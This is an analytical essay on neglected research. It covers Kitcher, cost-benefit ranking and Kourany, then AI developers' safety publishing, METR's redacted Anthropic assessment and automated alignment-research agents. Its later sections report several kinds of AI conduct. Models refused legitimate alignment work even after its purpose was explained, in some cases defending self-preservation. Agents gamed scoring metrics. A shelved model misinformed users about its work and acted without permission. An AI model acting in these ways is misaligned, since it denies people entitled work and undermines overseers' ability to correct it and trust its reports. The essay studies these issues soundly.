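Critics usually object that this conversation never takes place. Kitcher agrees that it can't, and thinks that trying to imitate it across a whole population would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because discussion among real people is imperfect and expensive. He wants institutions that reach roughly the same decisions by other means. He treats the ideal as a goal, and how to reach it as a separate problem.

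Larroulet Philippi objects that nobody can know what Kitcher's deliberators would decide. He compares Kitcher with John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they will hold in it. Rawls gave them a short list of principles and assumed that they all wanted the same basic goods, yet philosophers still dispute whether he correctly worked out what they would choose. Kitcher's deliberators have different values and must decide how much to spend on every project in every field.

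Medical research concentrates on treatments that mostly benefit well-off patients. Kitcher thinks the deliberators would replace this pattern with a "fair-share principle", under which scientists would study each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, leaving aside how easy it is to study. Larroulet Philippi replies that the deliberators might just as well give priority to diseases of the worst-off people. The procedure doesn't determine which principle they would choose, so Kitcher's prediction may reflect his own values. The fair-share principle also can't help anyone choose between medicine and cosmology, because the suffering that disease causes doesn't measure the value of cosmology.

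Another critic, Keren (2013), argues in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science* that we have no reason to adopt the ideal at all. Fernández Pinto (2015) objects in *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* that Kitcher took too little account of how commerce has changed research.

A funder could hold a small real version of the conversation, but Larroulet Philippi doubts that we could learn from it what the ideal deliberators would decide. The European Commission tried to involve citizens and civil society organisations in setting research agendas, but LSE Blogs reports that funders have so far found this difficult.

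Kitcher's ideal can still be useful without a complete answer. Larroulet Philippi cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that people can recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. For instance, we don't need a theory of the perfectly just society to see that less discrimination against women is more just. Similarly, if the committee that funds air research has never heard from anyone who lives near a refinery, hearing from those residents would probably improve its decisions.

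### Comparing expected value

A funder could instead compare studies by their expected benefit per dollar. This is *pB*/*C*, where *B* is the benefit of having the answer, *p* is the chance that the study will provide it and *C* is the study's cost.

Suppose the refinery study costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of producing a clear answer worth $20 million to the people it affects. Its expected benefit is $6 million, or $3 per dollar spent. Suppose a lead paint study costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of producing an answer worth $5 million. Its expected benefit is $4 million, or $4 per dollar spent. On these invented numbers, the county should study lead paint first.

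This standard deals well with settled questions. An answer is valuable mostly because it lets people make better decisions, and another study of MMR would almost certainly repeat what scientists already know. The reaction to the 2003 study also gives little reason to expect that a new one would reassure parents.

But the estimates usually come from the same institutions that neglected the question. In the example, the refinery study would rank above the lead study if its chance of success were above 40%, but the experts who put that chance at 30% may have spent their careers measuring long-term averages. If past neglect is what made the question hard to answer, even an accurate estimate can lead to it being neglected again in the next budget.

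Funders can't easily correct such estimates from experience either. They can check how many funded projects succeeded, but they seldom learn how the rejected ones would have turned out. A funder who always underestimated research on short bursts might never discover the mistake.

It would help to have independent experts estimate the chance of success and residents estimate the benefit, and to publish the chance at which the ranking changes, here 40%. The county and the residents could then argue about whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is more manageable than arguing about whether the study matters.

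No estimate can settle how to share benefits among people. Larroulet Philippi imagines two diseases, one of them harder or more expensive to treat. Funders who accept the same figures can still divide their money differently. One who wants the most benefit per dollar will favour the easier disease, one who believes that patients have an equal claim to effort will spend the same on both, and one who wants equal results will spend more on the harder disease.

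### The market in the background

Syed Raza complains in the magazine Science for the People that Hess takes capitalism for granted, and his complaint also applies to who decides which unasked questions were worth asking. Raza lists the "marginalization of all unprofitable aspects of existence" among capitalism's effects. If he is right, the market influences which demands challengers can win as well as what funders pay for. In one case he takes from Hess's book, Iceland Foods responded to public pressure by marketing alternatives to genetically modified food. The campaigners had an ally in the company because it could sell what they wanted. People who want a study that nobody can profit from have no such ally, and may learn to ask for something else.

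Raza connects Hess's silence to a wider decline of anti-capitalist theory in universities, where he thinks academic incentives reward distorted versions of radical ideas. This would mean that the study of undone science has itself been partly shaped by the kind of incentives that leave research undone. He may be right, but his review doesn't offer another way to decide which questions deserve research. Abolishing private industry wouldn't be enough, since the Soviet Union did so and still suppressed genetics for years. Raza's criticism is most useful as a warning that challengers' demands may already reflect what they think they can get.

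### When not knowing may be better

The philosopher Janet Kourany argues in a chapter of Kourany and Carrier's *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020) that having an answer is not always good, although challengers, deliberators and cost-benefit analysts all tend to treat it as good. She and Carrier call ignorance virtuous when researchers deliberately accept it because of their values. Her main example is research into whether intelligence differs between the sexes or between racial groups, especially for biological reasons.

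Kourany points out that scientists have claimed for centuries that women are intellectually inferior, but have kept changing the reason. In the seventeenth century they said women's brains were too "cold" and "soft" for rigorous thought, and in the late nineteenth century they said thinking shrivelled women's ovaries. Critics answered each claim, but new claims kept the stereotype alive. Kourany cites experiments in which women did worse at mathematics after hearing that women's underachievement was genetic.

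Kourany's argument relies on precedents. A 1974 American law led to review boards that can stop research that fails to protect its participants. A 1993 law required publicly funded medical research to include women and minority men, whom researchers had often left out of drug trials. If scientists must already give up some freedom to protect other people's rights, she sees no reason to exempt research that undermines equality.

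Kourany considers the argument that the research is harmless in itself and that racism and sexism do the damage. She answers that circumstances can make research dangerous. In 2001, Australian scientists hoping to sterilise mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, and the technique might also work on smallpox. Because terrorists might use such results, journal editors and government advisers introduced reviews that weigh harm against benefit. Kourany proposes a similar national board for the social sciences, whose members could include advocates for racial, ethnic and gender groups.

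The psychologists Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams object that when colleagues and funders silence scientists for asking a question, science starts to resemble religion. James Flynn, another psychologist, argued that a ban also removes all the discussion the topic might have inspired. The dispute over group differences led to his work on the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores from one generation to the next, which showed that biology alone does not determine the scores. Kourany, who defends leaving the question of group differences unasked, answers that Flynn counts what this research produced but ignores what scientists might have done instead, such as more work on the strengths of minority children.

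Her reply is reasonable, but nobody can show that the alternative research would have taken place. A board that could stop harmful research might also have stopped the work that refuted harmful claims, which people would go on making without any research. Her case is much stronger for a dangerous virus than for a disputed theory that critics can test. Still, even someone who rejects her proposal can accept that a question isn't necessarily worth investigating just because an outside group wants an answer and a powerful group resists it.

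### Naming the standard

The standards of worth can lead to different conclusions about the same question. The table applies three of them to the refinery's neighbours, the vaccine campaign and the rare disease with two hundred patients.

| Whose standard | Illness from short bursts of pollution | Another study of MMR and autism | A trial for a rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| The challenger's | Worth doing, because residents want it | Worth doing, because campaigners want it | Worth doing if patients or relatives ask for it |
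| Kitcher's ideal public | Probably worth doing | Probably not | Depends on how much weight small groups get |
| Expected benefit per dollar | Depends on the chance of a clear answer | Not worth doing | Probably not, because so few people would benefit |

When several standards support a study, an analyst can argue for it without choosing between them. But if the standards conflict, as they do over the rare disease, the analyst can call the trial undone science only by one of them and should say which. The analyst might write, "The patients want this trial, and it would deserve funding if every patient has an equal claim to research." An opponent could then reject the equal claim, or accept it and argue about the cost.

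The analyst should also say which research would lose funding if the neglected study were funded, since the people who would benefit from that research may have no one arguing for them. If nobody has asked for the missing study, the judgment that it is worth doing is the analyst's own, and readers need to know that so they don't mistake it for a community's wish.

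## What AI companies' own safety research covers and leaves out

An AI developer has more control over research on its products than a refinery has over research on the air around it. A refinery's neighbours can sample the air with a bucket, but only the developer can see what its chatbot tells millions of people in private. Developers also employ many of the scientists who study AI safety, and the answers to some of their questions could cost their employer money.

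*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers publish, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, a free research database, and the team added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

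They then filtered the papers with a keyword search, keeping only those with a word such as "safety", "bias", "testing" or "trust" in the title or abstract. This removed about half. They used an OpenAI language model to select the remaining papers that concerned safety or reliability, which left 1,178. They also used a model to put each of these into one of eight categories, based only on the title and abstract. To avoid counting joint work twice, they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. The counts below use this adjustment.

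### What the companies publish

The companies published 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. About one in six of the company papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with one in eight of the university papers, so the companies don't neglect safety as a whole. Other researchers cite company papers an average of 78 times each and university papers 22 times. These citation figures are rough, since the data leave out the 13,000 citations of one OpenAI paper on alignment.

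The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and most of the testing took place before release. Both categories include work that makes a product better as well as safer. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making a system "functional, helpful, and harmless", and their testing category includes ordinary performance benchmarks. Company research on ethics and bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues report that only academics now give these topics attention. Throughout the period, the companies published little on policy or on risks that arise after release. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, which developers use to block harmful requests and answers in live products.

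The team also searched all the generative AI papers, not only the safety papers, for eight topics they considered high-risk once a system is in use. They found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' output, and 217 university papers, or 6%. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the number of papers the companies would have published on each topic if they had devoted the same share of their output to it as the universities did.

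| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Company papers at the universities' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |

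The companies published at a much lower rate than the universities on medicine and misinformation, and at twice the universities' rate on false statements and coding errors. Customers notice errors, so a developer has a good commercial reason to study them. But the companies did not fall short on persuasion, disclosure or copyright, which suggests that they weren't simply avoiding threatening questions. They published on copyright at about the same low rate as the universities, even though nearly 30 copyright lawsuits were under way when Strauss and colleagues wrote. There were only five copyright papers in total, so the copyright comparison is weak evidence either way.

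The 4% and 6% are also loose measures of attention to risk. The search counted any paper whose abstract mentioned a hospital, and only 26% of the medical papers were about safety or reliability. The search could also miss relevant work. Strauss and colleagues found no paper in either group on addiction to AI products or relationships with them, although families had sued Character.ai, alleging that its chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers. But the search for research on behaviour relied on words such as "addictive", "persuasion" and "sycophancy" (a model's tendency to flatter), so it could have missed a study of emotional dependence on a chatbot that used none of them.

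### Which explanations survive

Some of the apparent gap may be unpublished research. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests, and they could not count internal work. There is evidence that such work exists. A risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Strauss and colleagues also acknowledge that companies revise their models in response to users' experience. Their count is good evidence that the public knows little about deployed systems, but it can't show that developers haven't studied them.

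Difficulty could explain part of the gap in medicine. Several of the six universities have medical schools with doctors and patients, and a software company usually has neither. Strauss and colleagues did not compare questions of equal difficulty, so they cannot say how much of the gap difficulty explains.

Developers are better placed than outsiders to study live products because they have the conversation logs and records of failures. Outsiders mostly work from incidents that reach the press and a few collections of chats. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) describes a broader shift of AI research to private laboratories with privileged access to data, computing power and engineers, which makes it harder for universities to examine or challenge the systems. Lack of access may therefore explain why academics publish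 so little on deployed products, but it can't explain why the companies also publish little.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. People who hold this philosophy worry most about what a powerful model might do on its own, so they study the model more than the product built around it. The two causes are hard to separate because either would lead a company to do a lot of alignment research and testing. Comparing the companies with non-profits whose researchers hold the same beliefs but have no AI product to sell could help, but Strauss and colleagues included no such group. If these non-profits also published little about, say, addictive chatbots, belief alone might explain the companies' choices, whereas if they published much more, commercial interests would be a likelier cause.

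They are also advocates who want developers to open their records to outsiders. Their team belongs to the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. For high-risk uses, they propose that companies supply privacy-protected logs of events, traces of how the system operated and details of each model version. Approved academics would get limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies and researchers who took part would get some protection from lawsuits.

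Their campaign may have influenced what they looked for and how they presented it. They list the 4% and 6% among their core findings but report in a footnote that a larger share of company papers concern safety. They did publish their search terms, so a critic can repeat the count with different ones. Campaigning for disclosure doesn't disqualify them from identifying undone science, since the usual definition requires an outside group that wants the research.

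Control over data is the structural explanation that best fits the evidence. A developer can keep its logs private because it is worried about lawsuits and competitors, without considering any particular study, and outside researchers then can't do the work even if they have funding. As a result, a question about the effects of a deployed chatbot could go unanswered in public for years. Counting published papers can't show whether anyone inside the company has answered it.

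### A test that cost OpenAI a release

Developers do sometimes ask questions whose answers hurt them. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on two measures in the company's alignment tests. It was more deceptive, sometimes misinforming users about what it had or hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without permission and at times used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

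Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model wasn't reliable enough to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it had shelved the model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's researchers had investigated whether a valuable product deceived its users, and the company acted on an unwelcome finding and discussed it publicly. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that developers avoid every threatening question.

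It is easier to reconcile with the pattern Strauss and colleagues found, because these were pre-release alignment tests, the kind of research companies already do most. OpenAI's interests also partly coincided with its users', since few customers would want to keep paying for an agent that lies about its work. A harder case for a developer would be a product that customers love but that harms them, such as a chatbot so agreeable that people stop seeing their friends. Testing for that harm could threaten sales even if nobody complained.

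Zeff calls the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It may be rare because few models fail such tests, because companies release models that fail, or because they cancel others without announcing it. Outsiders would need the test results for released models, as well as for this one, to know which.

Some evidence suggests that companies also hold research back. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a press report by Heikkilä and Morris that the company may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons. Competition is probably not the only reason, because publications also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington, which have no competing chatbots.

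A company might withhold research because competitors could copy the method or because the result is embarrassing, and these motives can be hard to tell apart. For example, a paper showing how a company's safeguards fail might help a competitor and also put off customers, and the company could truthfully give only the first reason for withholding it.

### Done but unseen

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic is a case where the research exists but the public cannot examine it. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks there, from August to October, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models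 for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents these conclusions without most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and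 could not discuss.

METR's evidence, like a refinery company's secret health survey, comes from research that was done but kept hidden, though in this case outsiders know that the evidence exists. In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

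Withholding evidence can also change what readers believe about a finding. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that a figure above two seemed plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was a fair summary of its best guess, but readers couldn't tell how close to two the company thought the speedup was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

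Anthropic had faced a similar problem with evidence about an earlier jump in its models' abilities. *Over eight months of progress in two* reproduces a passage in which the company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers and not to AI. The company called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". If competitors could learn from the details how to make the same advance, the company has a real reason for secrecy. But that secrecy also means that outsiders must rely on the company's word about whether AI is already improving AI.

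Companies don't always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The autumn assessment dealt more directly with how a company makes progress, so Anthropic's commercial explanation is believable. A better check would be to compare how often Anthropic removed unflattering evidence with how often it removed reassuring evidence of equal commercial value. METR's staff could do this because they saw both.

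METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to weigh it. Another team might arrive at 1.3 or 3 from the same evidence, but no other team can do that analysis until Anthropic allows it.

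## How AI research agents narrow or decline alignment questions

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research largely by themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem, computers to work on and a forum for sharing findings. The agents did not choose the problem, but they proposed ideas, wrote code, ran experiments and decided what to try next.

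### One problem and one score

Weak-to-strong supervision is the problem of training a capable model when the only available teacher is less capable. People will face a version of it if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, a small model stood in for the people and a larger one for the smarter system.

For the main task, a model read two chatbot replies and predicted which was better. The small model labelled the training examples, with many mistakes. The agents had to find a way of training the larger model on those labels so that it would end up better than its teacher. Wen and colleagues scored each attempt by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

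PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5, while one that stays at 60% has a PGR of 0.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000 in total. With the invented figures above, the humans' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%.

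The comparison somewhat favours the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. They also used only existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit and adjust their methods to the test, so results on new tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking computer code, still double the human result. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at code.

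Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the model's score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgements too crudely, and think a richer way of questioning it might work. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical account, the method tested had scored 0.78, well below the best. Nobody reported trying the agents' best method on a commercial model, so the trial doesn't show that it fails on one.

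### How varied the agents' methods were

Agents that chose their own starting points mostly chose the same ones. Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague direction, such as looking at the model's internal workings or changing how much each training example counts. They gave the other team no directions, and its agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team still scored almost three times as high as the humans, but it progressed more slowly than the directed team and finished lower.

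When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of ideas before there were any results to copy, that pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. Both teams also had a forum, so agents reading one another's results and copying what worked may not fully explain the pattern. The agents were copies of one model, and *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from May 2026, gives shared weights and training data as a reason to expect research agents to make correlated errors as well.

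To measure the variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. At each step they calculated the Shannon entropy of the ideas that the agents were pursuing:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of ideas that belong to a family, and the sum covers every family in use. The result, in bits, is zero if all the ideas belong to one family and highest when the agents spread their ideas evenly across the families. Eleven equally used families give log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If 90% of the ideas belong to one family and 1% to each of the other ten, the large family contributes 0.14 bits and the ten small ones together contribute 0.66, for a total of about 0.80 bits.

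The number of families is eleven in both cases, so counting them does not show the difference. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally used families that would have the same entropy, which is 11 in the even case and about 1.7 in the lopsided one. Nine agents that each pursue one idea at a time can be in at most nine families at once, so their entropy cannot exceed 3.17 bits. If eight of them share a family, it falls to 0.50 bits.

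The measure also depends on how someone defines the families. An analyst who split self-training into five kinds might find plenty of variety where Claude found little.

### Many methods, one question

All eleven families address the same question, which humans had fixed, along with the score, before any agent started. Every agent was trying to raise the PGR, so if Wen and colleagues had calculated the entropy of the questions instead of the methods, it would have been zero bits for both teams. Giving the agents different directions made their methods more varied but did not change the question.

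For example, an agent could have investigated whether a small model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a person judging a smarter system. If it doesn't, a method could score close to 1 and still be of little use to human supervisors. Human researchers would want to know this before relying on the method. But an agent that spent a day finding out would have had nothing to submit, because the answer wouldn't improve any predictions.

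Agents could also raise their score without addressing the question they were given. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model to pick that answer and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Both tricks produce accurate predictions, but neither shows how to learn from a weak supervisor. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks, and because the agents found so many ways around the original problem, they used mathematics and coding only to check finished methods. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports similar trouble in three research runs at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, where agents often misunderstood the spirit of a task when researchers used a metric as a stand-in for an alignment question.

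Anthropic picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it had one objective measure of success, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are less tidy. Wen and colleagues argue for starting with such problems. They say the field has far more promising directions than people to work on them, so every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is an hour taken from "vaguer, riskier bets" that need human judgement. If agents take over the well-specified problems, people can spend more time on the others.

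That could happen, and it would make automation a remedy for neglected research. Whether it does depends on how developers use the time they save. They could also have people keep designing tasks for agents, which now looks like the more productive job. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve against.

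Designing those evaluations is a large part of choosing the question. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) classes this design work as conceptual research, which covers what alignment should aim for and how to measure it. He finds it easy to imagine AI taking over the rest of experimental research but not this part. A developer could then have thousands of agents working only on questions its evaluation designers had thought of.

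### Ten failures with benchmarks

Anthropic's next experiment, in August 2026, gave agents more to work on. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten kinds of misbehaviour and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would reduce each one in small models. For each kind, they selected three to five benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score) and kept another hidden from the agents to check the results. The table shows how much the best method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

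| Failure | What the benchmarks penalise | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something the model has represented as false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data or tool results | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
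| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group determine the content | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acquiring things covertly, or doing harm for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling doubt | 39% |
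| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually worked in Petri too, a tool that uses one AI model to simulate conversations and test another. To stop agents from making a model safe but useless, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

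The ten failures had to be plausible in a deployed model and "widely studied". Requiring them to be widely studied is sensible for an experiment that needs reliable benchmarks, but it means that the agents could only add research where there was already a good deal of it. Chen and colleagues published another version of the report under the title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes the result more exactly.

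The agents then stayed close to the existing research on each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one published technique. On power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer some answers over others. Each project began with a literature survey. When Chen and colleagues removed it from a project on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this was a single run. The survey probably helps agents find good methods and also leads them to the same ones.

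The agents had little to gain in score from looking elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely a team of agents explored and how well it did, and assigning five agents different ideas written by people didn't help either. In the April experiment, by contrast, separate starting points had helped. But agents can produce unfamiliar methods when asked. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning methods were then more unusual than the ideas human researchers had proposed, and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In the Petri conversations, the unusual method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

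Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, they started 30 runs from the human ideas and let agents find their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest that today's agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

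That conclusion applies to choosing a method. The human participants, like the agents, had to propose a way of improving a given set of benchmarks. Nobody asked them which alignment failures mattered most or whether the list of ten was a good one, so the experiment can't show whether human guidance would help with those questions.

### What the list leaves out

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results for each failure using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing well on the others, but its score doesn't fall if it ignores anything the benchmarks don't measure.

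Anthropic gives political bias as an example of something the experiment didn't measure, and notes that some failures may be too rare or too recent for anyone to have built a benchmark. Chen and colleagues add failures that seemed too minor in weaker models to test for but could be dangerous in stronger ones. Without benchmarks, they write, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". Slow failures are also a problem. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training on one chip, but a failure that appears only after a model has worked for several days might need many long and expensive runs.

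The broad names in the table can hide smaller omissions. The sycophancy benchmarks test whether a model abandons the truth to agree with a user. A chatbot could pass them and still flatter people about their looks, or encourage them to talk to it all night. Someone who read only that agents had worked on sycophancy might think they had covered these behaviors too.

A list like this can perpetuate itself. Agents produce hundreds of methods for a failure that has benchmarks, which makes it even better studied. A failure without benchmarks gets no such work and remains a poor candidate for the next experiment. Chen and colleagues propose ways to break the pattern, including training a model to forecast new failures from those in earlier models and automatically turning a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a test. Both would help when a failure has left some trace in a model's behaviour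 and somebody has recognised it as a failure.

The choice of list matters more as agents move from small models to commercial ones. In the same report, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues warn that this result doesn't directly apply to alignment overall, because they measured only the ten failures. They estimate that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so a developer that wanted to save money could be tempted to ignore the warning.

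### Models that decline the work

In both Anthropic experiments, the agents took on the problem they were given, but models sometimes don't. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, came across this while studying whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would undermine safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 ("Opus 4.5 Preview"), and OpenAI's GPT-5.

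Another model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions, so the company and its research existed only in text. Souly and colleagues built each scenario from four parts:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or better at mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
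- whether the model worked alone or with a user

Souly and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused safety-related research, much more often than they refused general research such as improving mathematics. Opus 4.1 refused far less often, and GPT-5 hardly ever. The paper charts the refusal rates but does not give exact percentages in the text.

The model refused for three main reasons. Sometimes it objected to the direction of the research, saying for example that self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they thought it appropriate. In other cases it objected to taking part in its own training, which it said should happen under human oversight. It also refused some tasks as too broad, and would offer recommendations but not change training data or a model already in use.

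Models refused about as often when Souly and colleagues changed the scenario so that the research concerned another model and no longer threatened their own operation. This held for both safety-related and general research. The result is surprising because models did cite involvement in their own training as a reason for refusing. They may have switched to a different reason once that one no longer applied. Either way, a model's explanation for a refusal is weak evidence of the cause, and changing one part of the scenario at a time is a better way to identify it.

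The results don't show how often these models would have refused ordinary alignment research. Souly and colleagues chose the safety-related purposes because earlier versions of the models had reacted to them unusually. The model playing the user also had instructions to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes made harmless tasks sound suspicious. For example, it turned a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to do students' homework. Removing those instructions lowered refusals in Sonnet 4.5 but slightly raised them in Opus 4.5 Preview.

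Refusals did happen outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 declined to format text describing scenarios from this evaluation for one of the institute's researchers, on the grounds that the research involved deception. Another researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help until the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even when given that page. Both projects were alignment research, and the second addressed a problem that affects the whole evaluation.

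A refusal like this is easier to study than a human scientist's decision to drop a sensitive topic, because it appears in a log, where an analyst can count it. It is also easier to get around, since the researcher can explain the purpose, use another model or do the work by hand. But if a developer runs most of its research through one family of models, all the copies may decline the same topics, and a person has to notice the refusals before anyone can do the work another way.

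Some refusals may also be right. A model that won't alter its own training without human approval is following a rule that many safety researchers would want. The research it declines can go ahead once somebody approves it, unlike research that nobody will ever do.

### From refusals to unfinished tasks

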